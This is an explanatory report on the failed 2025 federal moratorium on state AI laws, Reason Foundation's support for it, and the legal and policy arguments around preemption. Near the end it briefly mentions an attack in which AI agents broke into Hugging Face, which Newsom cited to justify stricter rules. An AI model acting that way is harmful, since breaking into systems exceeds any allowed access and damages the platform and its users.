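# Reason Foundation and the federal moratorium on state AI laws

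## What was the moratorium, and why did the Senate strike it 99 to 1?

The moratorium was a provision in the 2025 federal budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing their laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The House of Representatives passed it in May 2025, and the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Reason Foundation is an American libertarian nonprofit that produces policy research and publishes Reason magazine. The magazine ran an essay in favour of the idea before the Senate voted, and the Foundation's policy side argued for it afterwards.

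The Constitution's Supremacy Clause allows federal law to override state law, which is called preemption. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, classed the provision as "express" preemption because Congress would have stated which state laws it meant to override. (Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, also wrote the Reason magazine essay. Adam Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.) Congress often preempts state rules to replace them with a federal rule, but here it offered none. For that reason the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the measure, treats a moratorium as a different legal instrument from ordinary preemption in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, though it concedes that the practical effect would have been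 much the same.

The moratorium's place in a budget reconciliation bill mattered as much as its wording. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by simple majority, with limited debate. But under the Byrd Rule, any senator can object to a provision that does not really concern the budget. The Senate parliamentarian advises on the objection, and keeping a provision that breaks the rule takes 60 votes.

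The moratorium was clearly going to have trouble meeting the rule, because a ban on enforcing state law neither spends nor raises money. Frazier and Thierer thought it was most vulnerable on two of the rule's six tests: whether a provision affects the budget at all, and whether any effect is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. Even Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who wanted Washington rather than 50 states to set AI rules, told reporters in May that he was unsure the ban could survive Senate procedure, according to Fortune (2025).

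### What the House passed

The moratorium was in section 43201 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1*, under a heading about modernising information technology. The section first gave the Department of Commerce $500 million for commercial AI and for replacing its old business systems. Under the contested provision that followed, for ten years from enactment, "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce" any law of its own "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws but could not have enforced them.

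The definitions were broad. An AI system meant any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs even partly on AI. An automated decision system meant any computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, whose simplified output materially influences or replaces a human decision. Such outputs include scores, classifications and recommendations. Even a fairly old-fashioned statistical formula for scoring rental applicants would seem to qualify.

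The moratorium's exceptions are harder to define than either side's summaries suggest. A state could still enforce any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty. It could also enforce a law that met three conditions. The law's primary purpose and effect had to be to remove obstacles to AI or to streamline procedures in a way that helped its adoption. The law could not impose a substantive requirement on AI unless federal law imposed that requirement or a generally applicable law imposed it equally on comparable non-AI systems. Any fee or bond had to be reasonable, cost-based and equal in its treatment of AI.

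The House joined the three conditions with "and". Read literally, the bill would exempt a state fraud statute only if the statute's main purpose was also to promote AI, which is not the main purpose of any fraud statute. Frazier and Thierer instead present the conditions as separate exemptions, so that an ordinary consumer protection law survives if it treats AI like everything else. Supporters could still argue that a general fraud law does not "regulate AI" and so never falls under the ban. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, made roughly that argument when he told a House hearing that states would stay free to use consumer protection laws that do not single out AI. The argument is reasonable, but a court would have had to accept it.

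There was much less room for dispute over laws that single out AI. *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, a staff summary from Cantwell, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, lists Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination, California's rules on disclosing training data, city bans on rent-setting algorithms, and state limits on how their own agencies buy and use AI. Under the criminal exception, a state could have prosecuted someone for spreading a sexually explicit deepfake, but a law written to let the victim sue would have been suspended. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted at least 200 affected laws, a figure that Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) repeated the day after the vote.

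The House text was softened slightly before it passed. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the first version on 14 May, 29 to 24 along party lines, according to the National Law Review. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that the criminal exception and the reference to interstate commerce came later, after the committee had talked to consumer protection groups. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to have the moratorium struck but lost in the Rules Committee. On 22 May the House passed the whole bill by one vote, 215 to 214.

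### Turning a ban into a condition on money

In the Senate, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz of Texas needed the moratorium to look like a budget measure to get past the Byrd Rule, so he tied it to a grant programme. The text he released on 5 June made compliance with a ten-year "temporary pause" a condition of receiving money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a federal fund of about $42.5 billion that pays for internet access through the states.

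Sources disagree about how far the moratorium was tied to BEAD funding. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington & Burling, says states would have had to comply to stay eligible for additional funds. The Center for American Progress says the first Senate draft mentioned BEAD only in passing and would have bound every state, whether or not it took BEAD money, and that Cruz made the link explicit only after the parliamentarian raised concerns. The Center also says the Senate version dropped the exception for criminal laws, which would have put at risk statutes such as Utah's ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

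CFO Dive reported that the parliamentarian accepted the provision on 21 June. By then the dispute had shifted to how much money a state could lose by defying the moratorium. Cruz's side said it would lose a share of a new $500 million fund. Opponents read the text as putting the full $42.5 billion in broadband grants at risk, and Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat whose staff wrote the summary, was still saying so on 25 June, after another rewrite. A state that valued its AI laws could perhaps give up its share of the $500 million, but it could hardly give up broadband grants it was already counting on.

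The change that got the moratorium past the parliamentarian also gave Republicans a new reason to dislike it. Axios (2025) reported that some thought their own states had AI laws worth keeping, and some resented the threat to popular internet grants. Cruz inherited the first problem from the House but created the second himself, though it is not obvious what else he could have done under reconciliation.

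### The five-year deal and the vote

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had objected from the beginning. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, and in May she told a hearing that Congress could not call for a moratorium until it had passed a preemptive law. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz negotiated a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image or voice. Andrews notes in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the compromise would have kept the tie to broadband funding.

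Critics pointed out that even an exempted law could fail if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and it was unclear what those words would mean in practice. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that this would lead to a wave of lawsuits, and that the court rulings would create a different kind of patchwork. Cantwell called the deal a giveaway to tech companies. Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025) argued that the new language fixed nothing.

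Blackburn dropped the deal less than 24 hours after making it. She said in a statement that the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" and that states must keep their powers until Congress passed laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act (reproduced in Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She then joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to delete the section.

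The Senate voted on removing the moratorium after 4 a.m. on 1 July, during a 27-hour series of votes on amendments. Cruz withdrew the compromise, urged colleagues to remove the moratorium and voted to remove it himself. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. The Senate passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, and President Trump signed it on 4 July.

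### Who wanted it and who did not

White House technology staff and the industry pushed for the moratorium. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) names Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, two of Trump's technology advisers, and describes the measure as the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told Cruz in May that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. The US Chamber of Commerce favoured a federal pause, and the trade association TechNet supported the Blackburn-Cruz revision. Frazier and Thierer also count Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, among the proponents.

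Forty state attorneys general opposed the moratorium, as did 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary in his first term. At least 260 state legislators signed a joint letter against it. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) puts the number at 520, with 260 Republicans, 259 Democrats and one independent. The organisations opposed ranged from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the Center for American Progress, and included unions, civil rights groups and faith-based groups. Parents who blamed online products for the deaths of their children also wrote to lawmakers, including Megan Garcia of Florida, who is suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to suicide.

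*Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that on the Senate floor Cruz blamed the moratorium's defeat on China, California governor Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", but did not mention the Republican officials who had opposed him. Their opposition defeated the moratorium, since the bill had no Democratic votes to lose. The bill had passed the House by a single vote, and Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia was among the House members who said they would not back the final version if it included the AI language.

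### How to read 99 to 1

The 99 to 1 vote suggests broader opposition to federal preemption than a head count does. All 47 Democrats and allied independents voted to strike the moratorium, and Blackburn brought the count to 48. Josh Hawley, Jerry Moran and Ron Johnson, Republicans whom News From The States listed as expected opponents of the moratorium, brought it to 51. Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski, who co-sponsored the amendment, brought it to 53. A simple majority was therefore in sight before any supporter of the moratorium changed sides.

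The other 46 votes to strike all came from Republicans, including Cruz, who had wanted the moratorium for months and said he would still have accepted the five-year version. Once the provision was sure to fail, voting to keep it would not have saved it, but would have meant defying one's own governor and delaying a bill that passed with no votes to spare. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* includes Cruz's concession, quoted by The Hill, that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter". Tillis's vote to keep the moratorium is unclear evidence that he supported it, because he opposed the budget bill as a whole.

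Cruz also claimed that the compromise could have "passed easily" had Blackburn stuck with it. That is doubtful, since by the same head count there were 52 votes to strike without hers. But some of those five other Republicans might have accepted the softer text, which they never voted on.

The Center for American Progress argued that the provision failed because its drafters had contorted it to fit reconciliation, and that most senators' opinion of preemption itself remained an open question, even though the group had every reason to present the 99-to-1 vote as a repudiation. Blackburn's objection was conditional, and Cantwell said afterward that the vote left room for a national framework. The vote did show that ten years of preemption with no federal protections attached could not keep Republicans united, even when they needed only a simple majority.

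The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw two ways to revive the moratorium, another reconciliation bill or a bipartisan compromise, but thought the collapse of Republican support might deter lawmakers for a while. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, calculated that a new moratorium would need the votes of seven Democratic senators under normal procedure, and concluded that it would have to be paired with some substantive federal AI policy. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, still promised to keep working on it. By mid-November, House Republican leaders were considering adding it to the annual defence bill.

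## Who at Reason backed the moratorium, when, and alongside whom?

Two articles about the moratorium appeared under the Reason name on 21 May 2025, the day before the House voted. Kevin Frazier argued without reservation for the full ten years in Reason magazine's *A 10-Year Pause on State AI Laws Is the Smart Move*. Gregory Ferenstein wrote *Congress attempts to standardize AI rules, but legal challenges remain* for Reason Foundation's policy site. He called the proposal "a welcome bid to safeguard free-market innovation" and then went through the ways it might fail. The Foundation published its fuller case, by Max Gulker and Marc Scribner, on 7 August, five weeks after the Senate struck the provision.

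### A think tank and the magazine it publishes

The Foundation's policy staff publish studies, commentaries and testimony at reason.org on subjects such as pensions, school choice, air traffic control and drug law, often with a particular legislature or agency in mind. The Foundation also publishes Reason magazine at reason.com, which runs journalism and opinion, some of it by people who hold no post at the Foundation. Ferenstein cited the magazine much as he would any other publication, introducing his explanation of the Byrd Rule with "As Reason magazine has written".

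The magazine's site also hosts a blog by law professors. The biographical note under a post by Volokh (2025) describes his opinions and those of his fellow bloggers as their own, "not endorsed by any institution". That disclaimer covers only the blog, but similar caution makes sense for a signed essay by an outsider like Frazier. The editors thought his essay worth printing and may well have agreed with it, but printing it did not commit the Foundation to supporting a ten-year moratorium.

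Formal filings are the clearest evidence of what the Foundation wants as an organisation. In *Best practices in building a federal comprehensive data privacy and security framework* (2025), for instance, two of its analysts answered a House inquiry "on behalf of Reason Foundation". A commentary at reason.org is weaker evidence because it appears under its authors' names alone, but it is stronger than an outsider's magazine essay, particularly when a senior member of staff writes it. Reason Foundation lists Gulker as its managing director of technology policy, so his articles on AI law are good evidence of what the policy side thinks.

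### From May to August 2025

Frazier was not on the Foundation's staff. In testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee, he introduced himself as the first AI Innovation and Law Fellow at the University of Texas School of Law. His magazine essay argued that 50 sets of rules would wear down small developers and that a pause would give Congress time to write one national framework. He was open about having attended a recent Meta summit on open-source AI, where he said he saw promising uses of AI. Meta was one of the companies that most wanted the moratorium, but Frazier's attendance does not mean he wrote on its behalf.

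Ferenstein was much less sure that the moratorium would work. He repeated a doubt that Gabriel Weil of Touro Law Center had posted on social media about whether the provision could comply with the Byrd Rule. He also expected trouble in the courts, which have long been wary of sweeping preemption in areas that states traditionally govern, such as civil rights and consumer protection. His example was *Lemmon v. Snap*, in which a federal appeals court let parents sue Snapchat's maker over an app design that had allegedly encouraged reckless driving. Federal law shields online companies from many suits over what their users post, but these parents had sued over the app's design.

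He also worried that the word "system" might not cover apps, such as chatbots, that are built on another company's model. In that case the moratorium would have missed many of the state bills it was meant to stop. This worry looks misplaced for the text the House passed, whose definition covered any tool that runs even partly on AI. His broader prediction, that Congress faced a much longer fight over what to protect AI developers from, has held up better.

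The Foundation published no letter or testimony on the moratorium in the second half of May. Ferenstein's commentary is the only item about it in Reason Foundation's (2025) list of publications for 15 to 29 May. In that fortnight, staff did make formal statements on other technology questions. Richard Sill and Adrian Moore sent the Federal Trade Commission comments on digital censorship, and Sill gave testimony on a Texas bill to extend the state's penal code to sexually explicit deepfakes. Texas could have continued to enforce such a law under the moratorium the House passed, which had an exception for criminal penalties.

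After the Senate vote, the policy side went back to individual state bills. On 3 July, Ferenstein wrote about Vermont's attempt to regulate political deepfakes, and on 8 July he and Gulker argued that existing laws deal with housing discrimination by AI. After the vote, no title on the list of commentaries from Reason Foundation (2025) mentions the moratorium until Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation*, published on 7 August.

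Gulker and Scribner wrote the article, according to the dated archive of Reason Foundation (2025). They started from the White House AI Action Plan of July and wanted a new moratorium on state laws that single out AI. Their article came far too late to affect Congress's moratorium proposal, which they referred to as one "from earlier this year".

According to Reason Foundation's technology page, Gulker, Moore and Sill had written testimony earlier in the year on best practices for developing an AI action plan. R Street had also made a submission about the plan. Neither filing is evidence that the White House took the advice.

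Twelve days after Gulker and Scribner's article, Ferenstein took a softer line in Reason Foundation's *Next steps after the Senate rejected an AI regulation moratorium*. He thought a law along the lines of the five-year compromise Blackburn and Cruz had negotiated might be able to pass. As he read it, the compromise would have stopped states from interfering with the development of large models but still let them act against particular misuses. It would probably have blocked a new version of California's SB 1047, a bill vetoed by Governor Newsom in 2024 that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest models.

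Ferenstein gave deceptive political videos as an example of what states could still have regulated. That is a generous reading, because the compromise exempted laws on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and those laws usually concern trade rather than election campaigns. The example is also in tension with the earlier article, in which Gulker and Scribner listed bans on AI images of politicians before elections among the laws that unfairly single AI out. They had also complained about state AI bills on child safety, a subject the compromise would have left to the states. The Foundation's writers all wanted some kind of moratorium, but they did not agree on which state laws it should stop.

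### R Street had the idea first

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute proposed a pause in 2024, a year before the House took one up. Tech Policy Press' *Why both sides are right and wrong about a moratorium* credits him with proposing it first and treats Frazier's magazine essay as developing the same argument. Thierer's "learning period", as he called it, would have blocked new general-purpose AI regulators, licensing schemes and open-ended liability for algorithms, along with state and local rules that hindered a national market.

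Thierer (2025), in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, proposed the moratorium to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 3 April 2025. He would have preferred that Congress first preempt state barriers to trade in AI comprehensively, but he doubted that lawmakers could agree on what a federal framework should contain, so he offered the moratorium as an alternative. He argued that it would give new products room to grow and give officials time to learn which problems deserved regulation.

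He had precedents in the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states and cities from imposing multiple or discriminatory taxes on internet access and online commerce, and a 2004 law that limited federal regulation of the new private human spaceflight industry. Congress made the tax ban permanent in 2016, and the spaceflight provision does not expire until 2028. Both laws reasonably support the idea that Congress can hold off regulation, but they give less assurance that a learning period will end when the learning is done.

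The House text was narrower than Thierer's proposal because it bound only states and localities, while he would have paused new federal rules as well. It was also broader, since it would have suspended state AI laws already in force. Thierer wrote mostly about new regulation, including Colorado's act, which had passed but not yet taken effect.

Thierer addressed his comments to Brett Guthrie, the committee's chairman, who announced the moratorium the following month. Judging from the timing, the comments may have helped shape the provision. The Foundation's privacy filing reached the same working group four days after Thierer's comments. Both organisations were answering the same request for information, so the close dates don't imply that they coordinated.

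The overlap in people is more substantial. Frazier and Thierer wrote R Street's guide to the moratorium together, and Thierer has also written for Reason magazine, including an article on Colorado's AI law as a cautionary tale. Ferenstein quoted the pair on the dangers of a "growing patchwork" in his May commentary for the Foundation. Readers who saw the case for the moratorium in all three places were therefore seeing much of the same two people's work, which may have made the support look wider than it was. The overlap does not show that R Street and Reason ran a campaign together.

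Frazier was also more cautious in the R Street guide than in the magazine, where he wrote a call to action. In the guide, he and Thierer treat it as an open question whether the ban would have covered general laws that affect AI only incidentally.

### The other supporters of 2025

Several free-market groups made the same case at about the same time. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) defended the House proposal for the Washington Legal Foundation on 30 May. Stout (2025) took it as given that regulation would come and asked whether it would come in a form that "maximizes social welfare". ICLE's *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* makes the point in nearly the same words. In *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, written for the Consumer Choice Center, Ossowski argued that people in California or Vermont should not miss out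 on new products because their legislators were more easily spooked than others. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025) on 17 June, while the Senate was still working on its version.

These groups drew on one another's work, as think tanks do. Thierer's later testimony to the House Judiciary Committee cites both Frazier and Stout in its footnotes.

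Nearly all of this writing cites 1,000 or more AI bills in state legislatures, but the sources define that count differently. AEI counts over 1,000 proposed in 2025 alone. The International Center for Law & Economics counts more than 1,000 introduced "in recent years", which must be an undercount if Thierer's April figures are right, since he gave 743 for 2024 and over 900 for the first three months of 2025. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, Thierer describes over 1,000 measures as "now pending". Most bills never become law, so none of these figures measures how many rules a company would have had to follow. AEI concedes in its article that the states had stopped some of the worst bills and that most legislative sessions were over for the year.

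The American right was divided on the moratorium. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that the House Freedom Caucus, a bloc of hard-line conservative Republicans, opposed it, as did the Heritage Foundation's advocacy arm. Ferenstein's August article quotes Vice President Vance telling the comedian Theo Von that he could "go both ways". Vance said he did not want California's "progressive regulations" to control AI, but that if a state could not protect its artists, Washington might not be protecting them either.

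The moratorium's other supporters most liked to cite Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, because he was a Democrat and had signed the best-known state AI law. Accounts of his position vary in strength. Frazier's essay says he supported the concept of a consistent national strategy. Ferenstein wrote that Polis was "tentatively supportive" of a moratorium, citing an email from the governor's spokesperson to Bloomberg. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* later said that he had "endorsed the idea". These descriptions may all be accurate, but when Polis signed Colorado's law in 2024, he asked Congress for a "cohesive federal approach" that would preempt the states' differing rules, whereas the House moratorium would have removed those rules without replacing them with federal ones.

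## Why does Reason want Washington to override state AI laws, and do the arguments hold?

Frazier's essay in Reason magazine is mostly about the cost to small developers. Gulker and Scribner, in their Reason Foundation commentary, rely more on the Constitution. They argue that data doesn't naturally stop at state borders, so nearly all economic activity involving AI is interstate commerce, which the framers put under federal authority. Both texts add that existing law covers much of the harm AI might do.

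### Interstate commerce and the California effect

Besides inconsistent state laws, Gulker and Scribner worry that without federal control, California could end up regulating AI for the whole country. Under the California effect, a company that cannot afford to leave a big state's market, and does not want to build a separate product for it, follows that state's rules everywhere. Josh Pauzé applied the idea to AI in *California Wants to Write America's AI Rules*, which Reason published in September 2026. The state had called its AI framework a "guidebook for the nation", but Adam Thierer told Pauzé it was "a rule book".

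A company that objects to a state's rules can sue under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that lets courts strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce even where Congress has not legislated. These suits rarely succeed against laws that treat local and outside businesses alike, because under the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church*, such a law fails only if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The Supreme Court made these challenges even harder in 2023, when pork producers challenged a California animal welfare law that affected how farmers in other states raised pigs. The Court held that large effects outside California did not by themselves make the law invalid.

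Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* gives another reason such suits may fail. A federal court once struck down a New York law on adult material online because publishers could not tell which readers were in New York. Companies can now locate their users and switch features on or off by state, so judges have less reason to assume that one state's rule binds everyone. That argument is convincing for a disclosure notice or an age check, but less convincing for rules on training a large model, which a developer pays to train once and then sells to customers everywhere.

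The pork case limits what courts will do on their own and leaves Congress's power over commerce intact, so it doesn't defeat the Foundation's argument. If anything, it explains why people who want one national rule have to go to Congress. But having that power doesn't give Congress a reason to use it. Food and cars also cross state lines, and states still help regulate both.

A moratorium may also exceed Congress's power. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, write that under Supreme Court precedent Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private conduct there. Hester and Marcus (2025), in *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees*, thought the moratorium probably violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does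 not give to the federal government. They expected supporters to reply that AI is interstate commerce, and they expected years of lawsuits. A moratorium with no federal AI rules would be easier to challenge in court than a federal AI law that displaced state rules.

Congress sometimes overrides a single state's law. Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food, and less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a much weaker federal standard that replaced it. Fu and Phillips-Robins think overriding a state makes sense when it stands alone, its rule is bad, and the rule could realistically become the national standard. In September 2025 they found no AI law that met all three conditions. Colorado's came closest, but Virginia's governor had vetoed a similar bill and Texas had scaled back its own before passing it.

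The big states have since gained more influence than that assessment suggested. California, New York and Illinois have passed closely related laws on the most advanced models. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere they have customers, as global companies did with European privacy law. Gulker and Scribner were largely right about this, but the rule now spreading may not be a bad one. A year after publishing *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!*, AEI released *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), in which John Bailey compares the three laws and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

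### States as laboratories

Many conservatives dislike California's rules but still want states to be free to write their own. In *Senate's Rebranded AI Moratorium Is Fatally Flawed*, Cochrane and Fitzhenry (2025) of the Heritage Foundation cited Justice Louis Brandeis's idea of the states as laboratories of democracy. They asked why anyone should have to wait ten years for a new technology's harms to appear before trying a remedy. They accepted that some state rules would be bad, but argued that states should not lose the power to act when Congress had no plan of its own.

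They also thought the Senate version, which threatened states' broadband grants, would fail to constrain the states it was aimed at. California's grant was $1.9 billion against an annual state budget of about $327 billion, and New York's was $664.6 million against roughly $254 billion. Both states could refuse the money and keep their AI laws, but small rural states could not. The moratorium might therefore have left the California effect intact while stopping Utah, Florida or Tennessee from offering an alternative. This objection does not apply to the House text that Frazier defended, which bound every state.

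Some free-market writers also had doubts about preemption. AEI's *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025) is by a self-described defender of decentralised government who had been in the "mushy middle" on the issue. The writer considers it economically unwise for states to regulate national products, but politically unwise to move power to a more remote government. Federal AI rules could even be worse than state ones, in the writer's view, because Washington is slower to correct its mistakes.

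Supporters of preemption reply that states copy bad experiments as readily as good ones. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* cites examples including Nevada's and Illinois's bans on AI mental health care, while human therapists are scarce, and more than 50 proposals in 2025 to regulate prices set by algorithms. Legislators who copy a law before anyone has seen its results learn little from the experiment.

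However, Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported for the Associated Press that after governors vetoed or derailed sweeping bills, state legislators returned with narrower ones. Democratic states also aren't the only ones writing rules. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 14 states that passed laws on companion chatbots or something similar that year. Republicans fully controlled eight of them and Democrats six.

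### Frazier's three bills

Frazier argued that Google or Microsoft might absorb the cost of complying with 50 sets of rules, but that a small lab or university team would have to spend research money on tracking legislation and hiring lawyers. As an example, he asked readers to imagine that three pending bills became law: California's S.B. 813, Rhode Island's S.B. 358 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Weaker versions of two of these bills have since become law.

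As Frazier described S.B. 813, California's attorney general would have designated a private body to certify AI models and decertify those that fell short. The law Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 is milder. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to work out how it will recognise "independent verification organizations" competent to assess AI risks. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one or undergo an audit to operate in California. If someone sues over harm done by an AI system, an audit counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the bill, called the framework voluntary in its announcement.

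The law may become stricter. Pauzé told Reason's readers that it did not require audits, but that Newsom had just given an expert panel two months to consider tougher rules, including independent auditors inside the leading companies' labs.

The Rhode Island bill would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries their systems caused to people other than the user, however careful the developers had been. It was already in trouble when Frazier wrote his essay. BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) shows that a committee had recommended holding it for further study two months earlier, on 18 March 2025, and that it was dead by 20 June.

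Frazier also left out the parts that made the bill less severe. It applied only to models above certain levels of computing power and cost, and it gave developers two defences. A developer could show either that the AI had met the standard of care expected of a human doing the same job, or that it had failed to perform as intended in a way that would not have been negligent in a person.

A later bill, Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), would have supported Frazier's argument better. It keeps both defences, but it treats anyone who first trains an AI system, including by fine-tuning an existing model, as a developer, and it sets no minimum size. It mentions "covered" models without defining them. A two-person company that fine-tuned someone else's model could therefore have faced strict liability. The last step listed for the bill is another recommendation for further study,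 in March 2026.

Frazier had good reason to complain that the RAISE Act relied on vague standards of "reasonableness". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with a memo saying that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

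His suggestion that the act might burden smaller innovators more was much weaker. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the original bill applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. The final law drops the cost threshold but keeps the one for computing operations. It puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and exempts accredited universities doing academic research. Developers below the revenue threshold must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents only if they have trained a model above the computing threshold.

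### Do the enacted laws conflict?

S.B. 813 requires nothing of developers, so the RAISE Act is better compared with S.B. 53, California's 2025 law on advanced models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that both laws use the same thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk, and require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

| | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act |
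|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | No | Every two years |

Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the result "another unique state standard", and the differences do mean extra paperwork. But they don't conflict, since a company that reports within 72 hours satisfies both California and New York. Illinois will also require outside audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states let officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of some state duties, though in California and New York this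 covers only incident reports.

Before the Senate vote, O’Donoghue (2025), in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse*, looked for two state AI laws that no company could obey at the same time and found no clear case. She acknowledged that Colorado and Utah required different disclosures, so a company needed a separate process for each state, and that this cost startups relatively more.

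The cost argument is stronger for laws on how businesses use AI. Colorado's act, as passed, required documentation and impact assessments for AI used in decisions about housing, jobs, health care and education. It covered businesses that use these systems as well as their developers. Free State Foundation (2026) counted 726 state AI bills pending in March 2026, including one in Hawaii that would make companies using AI run testing and risk management programmes. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) argues that even laws on the largest models can indirectly affect startups, which build their products on those models. Engine speaks for startups, and some costs are plausibly passed on, but a developer publishing a safety framework is unlikely to change much for its customers.

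The complaint about a patchwork is also in tension with the complaint about California, because if all developers follow California's rules, they don't face 50 different regimes. Both problems could exist in different areas, and by late 2026 they roughly do. A few states have set a common template for the most advanced models, while laws on chatbots, pricing and hiring vary more.

### Does existing law already cover AI?

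Frazier pointed out that the attorneys general of California and New Jersey had listed existing laws that apply to AI, and that the Texas attorney general had already used a consumer protection statute against AI harms. He conceded that existing law might have gaps and asked legislators to check it before adding to it. Gulker and Scribner went further, arguing that nothing about AI places it beyond any existing law or agency.

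AEI's July 2025 article similarly argues for laws that punish a wrong regardless of the tool used. It quotes Colorado's definition of an AI system and challenges readers to explain why an ordinary light switch wouldn't qualify. This criticism of the drafting is fair, and a law against discrimination by any means avoids the problem.

But existing laws can apply to AI and still be hard to use. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that courts usually find discrimination only after it has happened, and that liability mostly falls on the employer or landlord. Suing the company that supplied the software is harder. Colorado's act put duties on that company before anyone used its product. Existing law did not impose those duties, even if they were excessive, as Governor Polis partly believed.

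Gulker and Scribner also argued that nobody knows which uses of AI will matter most, so laws based on guesses may push the technology in the wrong direction, and people will never find out what benefits they lost. They added that workers can adjust because technology replaces jobs over time rather than all at once.

Uncertainty also counts against fixing one policy for ten years. O'Donoghue thought states could respond faster than Washington, and she cited a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He may be wrong, but if he is right, a decade is a long time to bar states from responding. Gulker and Scribner had dismissed many state bills as based on worries about what future AI might do. But by September 2026, Newsom was justifying stricter rules by citing an attack that had already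 happened, in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Which laws would the Foundation stop?

Gulker and Scribner defend a moratorium on state laws governing the "design and performance" of AI models, but most of their complaints are about other kinds of laws: extra anti-discrimination duties for people who use AI in housing and hiring, scrutiny of personnel software, and bans on election deepfakes. Only their complaint about transparency rules for large developers clearly concerns the companies that build the models.

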